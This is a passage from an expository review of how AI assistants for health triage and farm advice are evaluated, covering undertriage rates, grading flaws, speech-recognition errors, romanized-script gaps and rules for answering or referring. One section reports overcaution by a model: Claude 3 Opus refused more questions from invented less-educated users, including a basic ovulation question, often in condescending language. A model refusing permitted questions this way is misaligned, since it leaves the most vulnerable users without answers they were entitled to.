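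Gabriel and colleagues also attribute a gain of up to 28.5 percentage points to built-in World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, but their experiment did not test this. All six models received the same prompt, which named the guidelines without including their text, and 28.5 points is the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. To measure the gain, they would have had to run the same model with and without the guidelines. One author set all the correct labels, and according to the paper, its author founded a clinical product that runs on Claude Sonnet. The gap between models is still useful to know because Llama 3.1 8B is about the size that might run on a cheap phone or a small local server in a clinic without reliable internet.

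### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested how well it recognised urgent cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Their supplement lists 39 scenarios, each written with and without measurements such as laboratory results. Each version had 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 1,248 prompts. For the main analysis, the researchers compared 960 answers, from 30 of the scenarios, with labels set by three physicians.

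The best-known result is that the service undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%, by advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. All 64 answers came from only two scenarios. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. In another test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the service made no such errors in 128 answers. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but underrated those still developing.

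Two other results matter for people with little access to care. When a patient could have stayed at home and the prompt included no measurements, the service recommended a doctor's visit 95% of the time. An unnecessary visit is a minor inconvenience in a city, but a villager may lose a day's work. When the researchers added remarks from friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, the share of answers in borderline cases that departed from the usual advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of these stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. Families often help people use an assistant, so it will receive their opinions too.

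*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same cases on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied how the models had to answer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

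| Test | Model | How graded | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Chosen letter against physicians' label | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original prompt | Six models | Chosen letter against the same label | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, patient's wording, free answer | Six models | Two model judges against the same label | 50% |
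| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, patient's wording, one-letter answer | Six models | Chosen letter against the same label | 21% |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | Physicians | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Physicians | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | Physicians | 22% |

Xiao and colleagues used different questions, so the table doesn't establish steady progress. In the middle rows, the measured rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the testing method, even though the models and the four emergency cases were the same.

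Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the models' free-text answers. For every answer counted as undertriage, the judges had chosen the label for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Yet most of these answers came from the two cases without measurements, in which the models had generally told the patient to be seen that day. The answers about ketoacidosis also told the patient to go to an emergency department if glucose or ketones were high or could not be checked. The judges did not count this conditional advice because they had instructions to score only the main recommendation.

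A doctor who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 such answers as safe, and did not think the emergency label for the asthma case was the only defensible one. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of free answers. Some of the measured errors therefore came from the labels and the grading. Conditional advice is still less safe for some users than for others. A patient with a glucose meter can act on it at once, while a caller without one has to hear and remember the last few words of a long sentence.

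The July 2026 test doesn't have these problems with letters and judges, and it still found errors. ChatGPT-5.5 gave a clinically acceptable answer to 88% of questions, but it undertriaged four of the 50 in which the patient needed immediate emergency care. Xiao and colleagues also asked every question twice, some days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent clinical advice on 94% of questions, and Grok 4.1 did so on 85%. An acceptable answer in testing therefore doesn't guarantee that a patient who asks the same question will get one.

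### What a good score can hide

Suppose two farm assistants each answer 95 of 100 golden questions correctly. In all five of its errors, Assistant A recommends planting 40 cm apart where the experts recommend 30 cm. Assistant B's five errors are all pesticide doses ten times too high. Now suppose 10,000 farmers put the same mix of questions to each assistant, one question per farmer, and follow the advice. For illustration, assume that the wrong spacing reduces a farmer's harvest by 5% and the wrong dose reduces it by half.

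| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Farmers who follow a wrong answer | 500 | 500 |
| Loss, in whole harvests | 25 | 250 |
| Farmers who spray a tenfold dose | 0 | 500 |

The two assistants have the same score, but B's advice destroys ten times as much food and may also poison people. Developers can fix this fairly easily by reporting dangerous errors separately and setting a stricter limit for them. *KrishokChat* (2026), a test set for Bengali farm advice, separates 11,224 questions about chemical treatments from 28,993 about general farming knowledge.

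Average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its cases needed immediate emergency care, which the models recognised well. They more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. On a phone line where most callers have minor complaints, the same models could score considerably lower.

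Rare errors are harder to detect because finding them takes a very large test. If an assistant answers *n* questions without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A perfect result on 114 questions would only rule out rates above about 2.6%. FarmerChat has given more than 8 million answers, so if one in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be more than 800 dangerous answers. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, a team would need to test about 30,000 questions and find no dangerous answers.

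The test questions would also have to resemble the ones people ask. Digital Green gave priority to the 20% of question types that make up 70% of its traffic, so an unusual crop or pest is more likely to be missing from its question set. Real questions are often vague. GPT-4 graded over 20,000 messages to FarmerChat and rated only 53% of those from the most active users as clear. One message read only "Coffee spraying". Speech recognition and translation add errors that a test typed in English cannot show. *KrishokChat* partly addresses these problems by holding back 1,000 real questions from farmers for a final test.

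Health tests can miss real use in the same way, as the Oxford trial showed. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* compares that trial with the ChatGPT Health test and advises patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage for now. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing models in conversations with scripted replies, so that a model can ask about a missing symptom and get an answer before anyone grades its advice. This would reward good questions but would not show whether real users understood them.

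#### When the judge makes the same mistake

A model judge that is given an approved answer mostly has to compare two texts. Without one, it relies on its own knowledge, which may contain the same errors as the assistant's. If both models treat fomesafen as safe on any broadleaf crop, the judge will approve the plan that killed Wu's sesame. A judge from another company may help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A judge may also favour answers from models related to it. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the conversational style of answers from versions of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that this could bias the scores.

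This weakness matters most once a service is running. A farmer's new question has no approved answer, so a judge that checks live advice must rely on its own knowledge or on retrieved documents. A golden question set helps a team choose a model and notice when an update makes it worse, but it cannot show whether the dose just given to a particular farmer is correct.

A judge could still help decide which answers experts should read. Suppose three answers in 30,000 are dangerous, and the judge flags 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of safe ones. It would flag about 300 answers, probably including two or three of the dangerous ones, and experts could read those 300 instead of all 30,000. But if the judge made the same mistake as the assistant, it might flag none of the three.

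## What goes wrong with speech, script and translation?

In most of the tests described so far, the assistant received a clean, typed question. On a voice service, it answers whatever text the speech and translation programs produce from the call. If those programs change the question, the assistant will answer the wrong one, however much it knows.

### How one question goes wrong

Suppose a farmer in Bihar asks in Hindi how much *dava* she needs for one acre of wheat. *Dava* means medicine, but farmers also call pesticides *dava*. The table gives one possible error at each step between her question and the spoken reply.

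| Step | Error | What she hears |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "Acre" (*ekad*) becomes "one" (*ek*) | The amount for a hectare, about two and a half times too much for her field |
| Translation into English | *Dava* becomes "insecticide", but she meant weedkiller | A dose of the wrong kind of product |
| Retrieval | The search finds a passage about a weaker version of her product | A dose that is too strong for her bottle |
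| Writing the answer | The model leaves out "not after flowering" | An instruction she may follow too late in the season |
| Translation and speech output | "0.5 ml" loses its decimal point | "5 ml", ten times the dose |

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) lists the first error among the frequent mistakes that speech recognition programs made on recordings from FarmerChat users. The other four errors are hypothetical, although mistranslation has also been a problem for ASHABot, the service for India's community health workers.

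In all five cases the farmer would hear a fluent Hindi sentence naming a product and an amount. The risk of an error also grows with each step. If each of the five steps independently worked 95% of the time, only 77% of questions would get through all of them without an error.

Whether she notices an error depends on what has changed. The speech programs also turned *gehun* (wheat) into *gaon* (village), and an answer about villages would puzzle any farmer. A changed area, unit or number is much harder to notice, because the answer is still about her wheat. Someone who can read might spot the missing acre in the on-screen transcript. A voice-only user has to work out from the answer how the system transcribed her question, unless the service reads it back to her first.

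Software that repairs garbled speech can make errors harder to notice. The Bengali telephone service *KrishokBondhu* uses fuzzy matching, which replaces an unrecognised word with a similar known one. When it picks the wrong word, the assistant receives a clear but incorrect question instead of a garbled one that it might have asked the caller to clarify.

One of *KrishokBondhu*'s published sample answers seems to have a unit error. It tells onion growers to start with 1 kg of urea per hectare, while Digital Green's experts put the first dose for rice at 60 kg. Onions and rice have different needs, but 1 kg per hectare would do almost nothing, so the figure may be meant for a much smaller plot. Another sample answer tells wheat farmers to read the package for the right dose of fungicide, although the developers chose speech to help people with limited literacy. Agricultural experts rated 72.7%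 of the service's answers as high quality and 18.2% as poor. Those percentages would fit a test of only 11 questions, and they do not measure how often the service misheard callers.

### How often speech programs mishear

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They count the words the program replaced, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words the person said. If a farmer says ten words and the program replaces one and drops another, the rate is 20%. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds many words, as OpenAI's Whisper did in Odia, a language of eastern India. Its rate there was 125.6%.

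That figure comes from Chandrashekar and colleagues at Digital Green, who ran 10,934 recordings through up to ten speech programs. Farmers and farm advisers made the recordings between June 2024 and February 2025. For African languages, *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five programs on unscripted speech, including podcasts and interviews. The table gives the lowest error rate any program achieved in each language.

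| Language | Test | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | Awobade and colleagues | 6.6% |
| Swahili | Awobade and colleagues | 7.1% |
| Hindi | Chandrashekar and colleagues | 16.2% |
| Hausa | Awobade and colleagues | 26.9% |
| Yoruba | Awobade and colleagues | 27.1% |
| Luganda | Awobade and colleagues | 31.5% |
| Telugu | Chandrashekar and colleagues | 33.2% |
| Odia | Chandrashekar and colleagues | 35.1% |
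| Fulani | Awobade and colleagues | 35.2% |

The two tests used different recordings, and the Fulani figure comes from very few sentences, so small differences mean little, but large ones matter. A Swahili speaker can expect a program to get most sentences nearly right, while for a Fulani speaker it may get one word in three wrong. The choice of program also matters, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 72.9% of the Fulani words wrong.

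The word error rate counts all words equally, so it is a rough guide to whether the farmer will get the right advice. One of the most common "errors" in the Hindi recordings was *makka* written as *makai*, though both words mean maize. Another was *dava* written as *dabav*, which changes the meaning to "pressure". Chandrashekar and colleagues therefore calculated a second rate in which crops, pests and farming practices count four times as much as other words. Google's speech program had the lowest plain error rate in Hindi (16.2%), so a team using the usual measure would have chosen it, but it came fifth on the weighted rate (24.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher plain rate but the lowest weighted rate (13.3%).

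The researchers also had GPT-4o compare transcripts from one leading program per language with what the farmer had said. It rated 37% of the Hindi transcripts, 27% of the Telugu ones and 50% of the Odia ones as having errors serious enough to change the advice, or as having lost the meaning. Nobody checked these ratings against human experts, and it is odd that Telugu did better than Hindi even though its word error rate was twice as high. This may be partly because Telugu questions tend to be shorter. Even if the true shares are half as large, transcription errors would spoil far more answers than the dosage errors that Digital Green found in its typed tests.

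Other people's voices cause many of the mistakes. Farmers often ask their questions with neighbours or family around them, and background talk was the most common problem in all three languages. When Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed everyone in the Hindi recordings, its error rate was 53.5%. Keeping only the main speaker's words cut it to 18.5%. This is an easy improvement, and it matters most for users who need a relative beside them to work the phone.

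Awobade and colleagues also sorted their African recordings by topic. Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 36.7% on farming and 29.9% on health. Sahara-v2, a program trained for African speech, had a rate of 16.1% on both. These figures are rough, because a model assigned the topics and only 42% of the topic labels that people checked were correct. The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. In sentences containing numbers, Sahara-v2 got 20.3% of the words wrong. That rate covers every word, so it doesn't show how often the numbers were wrong, which matters most to someone asking about a dose.

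Speech recognition can make many errors even when users speak English. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested programs on medical speech in African-accented English. The best had an error rate of 15.3%, while Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Azure ranged from 24% to 30%.

#### Words that no dataset contains

Speech programs do especially badly on words that nobody has written down. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) describes how the Indian company Farm Vaidya, advised by the International Food Policy Research Institute, built a voice agent for Telugu-speaking farmers. The first speech models it tried, which were free, had error rates of 50% or more in the field because of dialect, slang and noise. Farmers also used local names for crops and pests that were not in any textbook. Staff went from village to village recording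 conversations and collected more than 5,000 of these terms.

Farm Vaidya is aiming for a word error rate below 3%, which is very ambitious given that the best program made errors on a third of the words in FarmerChat's Telugu recordings. Ramadugo is the company's chief executive, and the article gives no error rate for the finished agent. It does report that the agent sometimes gave wrong doses or skipped a question it should have asked, and that the team had to rewrite the agent's instructions several times.

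A lack of recordings also holds back health services in Ghana. Moore, Asare and colleagues built KasaHealth, which answers young people's questions about sexual health by voice in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe (*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2026). They concluded that the main obstacle is the shortage of checked recordings on the subject, more than the models or computing power. Of the 50 people who tried the service, 92% would recommend it but only 72% rated its translation as good or excellent, so some would evidently recommend a service they knew translated imperfectly.

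### When people type Indian languages in Roman letters

Many people in India type their own language in the Roman alphabet and spell words by sound. One parent wrote "Baby ko goindice, Hogya", meaning that the baby had jaundice. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models sort such messages by urgency, using 3,156 real WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal-health charity. Some were in English and the rest in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi or Nepali. More than half were in one of these other languages but written in Roman letters.

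Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The researchers got the correct labels by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B vote on each message after reading the reply from one of the charity's medical staff. The models under test saw only the message. The researchers checked the voting method on 300 messages that people with clinical training had labelled. The vote found 86.8% of the emergencies and 96.8% of the non-emergencies, but only 46.7% of the messages that those people had labelled too vague.

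The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall, as in Digital Green's fact test. For emergencies, precision is the share of flagged messages that are emergencies, and recall is the share of emergencies that the model flags. An overall F1 averages the results for the three labels.

On average, models scored 5 to 12 points lower on messages in Roman letters than on messages in the language's own script. The gap varied greatly between languages:

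| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5, own script | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Roman | Qwen3-80B, own script | Qwen3-80B, Roman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.8% | 81.6% | 82.1% | 77.1% |
| Punjabi | 81.2% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 69.2% |
| Marathi | 78.6% | 61.4% | 79.0% | 53.0% |
| Kannada | 83.7% | 65.4% | 83.7% | 57.3% |

The average F1 was higher for Roman-script messages that included some English words (80.3%) than for those that did not (70.4%). This probably puts people who know little English at a further disadvantage.

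#### Understanding the message and choosing the wrong label

The models often seemed to understand the messages they mislabelled. One person wrote "Tika kb lgega isko", asking when a child would get a vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated this correctly and described it as a question about vaccine timing, but then labelled it too vague, although it had labelled a similar question in Hindi script as not an emergency. GPT-4o did the same with a question about what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose the label, but the correct translation shows that it could read the words.

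An experiment with the script supports this reading. When the researchers had GPT-4o convert the Roman messages into each language's own script, its F1 rose from 75.3% to 80.1%, close to the 81.3% it scored on messages that people had typed in that script. Translating the messages into English raised it only to 77.5%. So most of the gap came from the spelling, not from the kinds of problems that people described in Roman letters. A service could add this conversion step fairly cheaply. For voice-only users, the speech program chooses the script, and developers should probably make it write Marathi in Marathi script.

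Missed emergencies were a minority of the extra errors. Across the five best models, the share of emergencies missed rose from 6.5% in the languages' own scripts to 7.7% in Roman letters, while the share of messages wrongly labelled too vague nearly doubled, from 11.0% to 20.2%. Some of these labels may not be errors, because the vote that set the correct labels produced "too vague" much less often than people chose it. The voters had also read the expert's reply, which could settle what an unclear message meant. If the service responds to a vague message by asking for more detail, a wrong label delays the user, but if it gives a standard reply and stops, a mother with a simple question gets no answer.

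Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one charity. They took the 41 million people its programmes have reached since 2014, assumed that 56% would write in Roman letters, as in their sample, and multiplied the resulting 23 million by 8.5%, the average gap in scores. This projection is rough, because a gap of 8.5 points in F1 does not mean that 8.5% more messages get the wrong label. It also assumes that everyone the programmes have reached would send one message to an AI triage service. Most of the errors would be needless "too vague" labels.

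### Do less-educated users get worse answers to the same question?

A model might also treat people differently because of who they seem to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions with a short introduction from an invented user. One user was an American neuroscientist with a doctorate, and another was Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and spoke imperfect English.

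All three models did worse for less-educated users on a set of questions about common misconceptions. On school science questions, Claude 3 Opus got 95.6% right with no introduction but only 69.3% for a less-educated user from Iran. GPT-4's score hardly changed in the same comparison. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users, against 3.6% with no introduction. It refused to tell one invented villager when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the question for other users. That would be a serious fault in a pregnancy service. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the refusals to less-educated users that they read.

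These models are long out of date, and the invented users were caricatures. Real people seldom describe themselves before asking about a sick child, and a later experiment suggests that describing oneself may cause much of the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared stating an identity with using a dialect, on two small open-weight models. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the request was in African American English or Singapore English instead, refusals fell to nearly zero, though the answers on sensitive subjects were also more negative. The experiment covered race and nationality, so it is only indirect evidence about education. Still, an operator who tells the model that its user is a farmer with little schooling, to get simpler words, should test whether the answers also become less accurate.

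The closest test on a recent model found very little difference between wording styles. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote medical exam questions in the style of different users and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. The model answered 82.4% correctly in low-literacy wording and 82.9% in an educated user's wording, a gap that could easily be chance. Adding expert instructions on how to reason raised the score to 83.4%. These results are reassuring about wording, but a model wrote all the versions, in English, and was instructed to keep every clinical fact. Real patients leave facts out, as the Oxford trial showed, and they do not provide four answers to choose from.

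Other medical tests are less reassuring. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models lose accuracy when cases are in patients' own words. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changing the language style but not the clinical content altered models' treatment advice more than clinicians'.

Outside medicine, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 downloadable models on writing tasks, with requests in more and less fluent English. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but a poorly organised request or a limited vocabulary led to a weaker answer. Each one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The effect is small for each aspect, but one request may be weak in several. A spoken question from a worried parent is likely to be badly organised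 even when every word is clear.

A model may also tell some users less than others, which multiple-choice tests cannot detect. *MIRA* (2026) is a bilingual test for answers that read well but leave out or weaken important medical content when the question shows signs of low health literacy. A short, plain answer suits a caller who has to remember it, but she is also the least likely to know when it should have included a warning.

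Jin and colleagues propose having a model rewrite each question more clearly before the assistant answers it. This raised accuracy on the low-literacy versions from 82.4% to 83.4%, about as much as expert instructions did. Rewriting also adds another step where the question can change, and a caller would not hear the new version unless the service read it to her.

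## When should the assistant answer, ask, hold back or refer?

An assistant can answer a question, ask for a missing fact, decline to answer (abstention), or send the user to a person or place that can help, such as a clinic or a farm office (referral). The best choice depends partly on the user, because an error does less damage to someone who will notice it.

### A rule for when to answer

A simple rule needs five quantities:

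- *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- *B* is the benefit of a right answer.
- *H* is the harm of a wrong answer that the user acts on.
- *d* is the share of wrong answers that the user catches before acting.
- *R* is the value of a referral.

The assistant should answer when

(1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*H* > *R*

The left side is the average value of answering, which is the benefit when the answer is right minus the harm when it is wrong and the user misses the mistake. Solving for *p* shows that answering beats referring when the chance of error is below (*B* − *R*) / (*B* + (1 − *d*)*H*).

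Suppose a right answer gains 40, a wrong one loses 400 and a referral gains 10. These figures are invented, but a dose that kills a crop could well cost a farmer ten times what the right dose would gain her.

| User | *d* | *R* | Answer if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches four errors in five | 0.8 | 10 | 25% |
| Catches no errors | 0 | 10 | 6.8% |
| Catches no errors and has nowhere to go for help | 0 | 0 | 9.1% |

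If the chance of error is 8%, the assistant should answer the first and third users and refer the second. When mistakes are this serious, having nowhere to refer a user justifies only slightly more risk, raising the limit on the chance of error from 6.8% to 9.1%.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to classify. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For the third user in the table, the target would be about 91% and the penalty ten points. The paper describes penalties based on real harm as impractical, because harm depends on the application and the users. The operator of a pesticide advice line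 knows both, so it could at least try to set such a penalty.

The rule makes several assumptions:

- Users never reject right answers. If the first user also rejected 20% of right answers, her limit would fall from 25% to about 20%.
- An error that the user catches costs nothing. In practice she has wasted time and still has no answer.
- One figure covers all harm. A real service would need separate figures for planting distances and pesticide doses.
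- *B*, *H* and *R* are relative to what the user would have done anyway. If she would have followed equally bad advice from a dealer, the assistant's error adds no harm.
- The assistant has a good estimate of *p*. This is the hardest condition to meet. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow a confidence target in their instructions, which an earlier method had failed to do. But a model's confidence in its answer will not reflect a misheard question.

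### How MATRI decides

MATRI is a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India. Carnegie Mellon University developed it with the health-technology company Nivi, the Population Council Institute and a hospital. It works in English, Hindi and Assamese, and does not diagnose or prescribe. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe how it handles a message:

1. It looks for signs of whether the message is about pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a newborn. Information already on the platform takes priority. If there is no sign either way, it assumes pregnancy.
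2. Fixed rules look for danger phrases such as "heavy bleeding" or "seizure". If none applies, a program translates the message into English and compares it with 22 descriptions of emergencies. A similarity score of 0.50 or more means an emergency, and 0.30 or more means same-day care.
3. For an emergency, MATRI sends a message written by experts and stops. Otherwise it searches a set of Indian maternal-health guidelines and picks out seven passages.
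4. A language model labels the message's urgency and drafts an answer using only those passages. If they are not enough, it should admit this, for example with "I don't have enough information to answer that accurately".
5. If the model's label is "emergency", the experts' message replaces the draft. If it is "same day", advice to seek care that day goes above the answer.

Each step has gaps. To avoid false alarms, the rules ignore a danger phrase if a word such as "not" appears in the 50 characters before it. This works for "I do not have heavy bleeding". But the rules would apparently also ignore the bleeding in "I could not sleep and have heavy bleeding", and the later steps would have to catch it.

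Retrieval also misses relevant passages, which could include the one on when to go to hospital. In a test on 100 artificial questions, the top ten results included at least one useful passage for 88% of questions, but on average they included only 43% of the passages that held part of the answer.

#### When symptoms are missing

MATRI has no separate step for asking the user a question. The message "Fever, not feeding" describes an emergency in a newborn, but MATRI applies its thresholds for a pregnant woman if the message does not mention a baby and the platform has no record of one. In that case, the model's instructions favour cautious guidance.

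The team's scoring guide for expert reviewers takes the same approach. A good response to an unclear message states a safe assumption and limits the advice, or gives general guidance with warning signs. A bad one gives specific advice without the clarification it needed, or refuses without helping. The guide has no category for a response that asks for the missing fact. Xu, Jha and Gottron write in *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot* that the team is working on ways to clarify messages.

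#### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

To test the sorting, experts wrote 150 patient profiles and labelled each as an immediate emergency, a case for same-day care or neither. The team turned each profile into a message in three languages, making 450 messages in all. MATRI failed to recommend care for 31 of the 270 messages in which the patient needed it, and recommended it for 24 of the 180 in which the patient did not.

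| Language | Immediate emergencies rated correctly | Rated "same day" | Missed | Same-day cases missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 of 45 | 5 | 0 | 8 of 45 | 8 of 60 |
| Hindi | 38 of 45 | 6 | 1 | 9 of 45 | 7 of 60 |
| Assamese | 39 of 45 | 3 | 3 | 10 of 45 | 9 of 60 |

Jha and colleagues report that 97% of immediate emergencies led to some advice to seek care. But only 87% led to advice with the right urgency, and a woman with heavy bleeding who is told to seek care "today" may wait for hours. The developers chose fixed rules and similarity scores for the first check because these fail in predictable ways. But 160 of MATRI's 263 referrals came only after the language model had drafted an answer, so most referrals depended on the model.

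Lowering the similarity thresholds would catch more of the missed cases but also send more healthy women to clinics. If a missed case does 20 times as much harm as a needless trip, the change is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 20 needless trips for each extra case it catches. We cannot tell from the test whether it would stay under that limit, because 60% of the test's patients needed care. Among 781 real questions, MATRI sent an expert-written message in only 17 cases, so women with ordinary questions would make most of the extra trips. *What does AI progress mean for health systems* also warns that AI triage may increase demand for care faster than clinics can expand. The resulting longer queues would make every referral less useful.

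Experts judged 15 of those 17 decisions correct, including all four that involved emergencies, and the other two were needless refusals. A review of the 17 decisions could not show whether there were emergencies among the remaining 764 questions.

The test on real questions also led the team to conclude that it needed the experts' messages in local languages. The messages were at first only in English, so a woman who wrote in Assamese about an emergency could have got a reply she could not read.

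### Repeating the question as heard

A caller who knows nothing about pesticides still knows what she asked. If the assistant starts by repeating her request, as in "You want weedkiller for one acre of wheat", she can catch a misheard word without having to read anything. This raises *d* with little effort, but only for mistakes in the question.

FarmerChat could benefit from such a step. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, report that FarmerChat treats a garbled transcript like a clean one. They had a language model compare one speech program's transcripts with human ones, and it rated the farmer's point as lost in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest. With the invented figures above, the limit for a user who catches nothing is 6.8%, so mishearing alone could reach that limit.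 The team has designed a check that flags a doubtful crop, chemical or dose so that the assistant can ask the farmer to confirm it, but has not yet measured how well the check works.

KrishokTech, a prototype for Bengali-speaking farmers, asks for confirmation when the crop in the farmer's question differs from the one in the photo. It gives no chemical advice until the farmer has chosen a crop. In tests reported in *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026), the prototype detected 453 of 454 such conflicts and raised no false alarms on 454 matching pairs of questions and photos, though 400 of the conflicts were artificial.

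Repeating every answer back to the caller makes calls longer, and some designers avoid it. FormBharo is a Hindi voice agent that enrols mothers in the maternal-health programmes of ARMMAN, the Indian organisation with the pregnancy chatbot. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) mark down the agent's replies if they repeat the caller's answer. Fixed rules check the answer instead, and the agent asks again if, for example, a phone number does not have ten digits. The rules cannot catch a ten-digit number with one wrong digit.

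In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in 99.7% of the form's fields correctly from perfect transcripts, but between 84.5% and 93.0% from transcripts produced by three speech programs. An advice line could keep calls short by repeating back only the words that would change the advice, such as the crop, the product, the amount or the patient's age.

### Asking for the one fact that matters

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) points out that rewriting a vague question more clearly cannot supply a fact the user never gave. It adds that models often respond to missing facts with generic advice or a list of possible answers and caveats, when they should ask the user for them.

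Missing facts can make a model's answers much less accurate. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), the model Qwen3-30B answered 58% to 69% of questions correctly on three sets of medical cases when it had limited information about the patient, and 86% to 91% when it had full information.

The decision rule can show how much value a question adds. A question adds none if the assistant would do the same whatever the caller replied. Suppose the chance of error is 10% on average and the caller catches none of the errors. Without a question, the assistant should refer everyone, for a value of 10 per caller. But one question, such as whether the baby is still feeding, might separate callers into two groups: 80% with a 2% chance of error and 20% with a 42% chance. The assistant could then answer the first group and refer the second, which would raise the average value to about 27.

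Models are not yet good at deciding when to ask. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 artificial patients. Each patient appeared four times, with between a quarter and all of the available information, and each time the model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician. The three models did not all agree in 137 of the 200 cases. Even when it had all the available information, Qwen asked for more half the time.

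The facts Qwen asked for did not clearly help it more than random facts did. It made a diagnosis 68% of the time after getting the fact it asked for and 57% of the time after getting a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Those diagnoses were correct 65% of the time with requested facts and 67% with random ones.

Yang and Wu also ran a version of Qwen that could only diagnose or abstain. The version that could also ask questions made 27 fewer correct diagnoses than this one and only two fewer wrong ones. If every case without a diagnosis counts as a referral, the two versions perform almost equally well on the invented figures. Both do far worse than referring everyone, partly because the cases were deliberately incomplete.

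Fixed rules can make this decision instead of the model. Of 200 treatment questions from farmers, 30 did not name a crop. KrishokTech stopped all 30 to ask for the crop and let the other 170 through. But its rule covers only the crop, and a fertiliser dose may also depend on what the farmer grew last season.

Some assistants ask the user for more information. In an example from *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025), a Hindi chatbot asks a farmer whose onion leaves are yellowing for the location, planting season and onion variety. Over the phone, every extra question adds several seconds and another chance to mishear, so a voice service should ask only when the reply could change its advice.

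### Doses people can measure

The evidence is against converting millilitres into teaspoons for someone who cannot read a measuring cup. Jayasinghe, Madhushika and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying household liquid medicine dosing errors in Sri Lanka*, measured how much spoons and cups from 50 homes held. A teaspoon should hold 5 ml, but the 45 they tested held between 2.9 and 7.8 ml. The 15 tablespoons held an average of 9 ml instead of 15 ml. The same spoken instruction could therefore give a child in one home more than twice the dose of a child in another. The US Food and Drug Administration also warns against using household spoons, according to *Correct administration aid for oral liquid medicines*.

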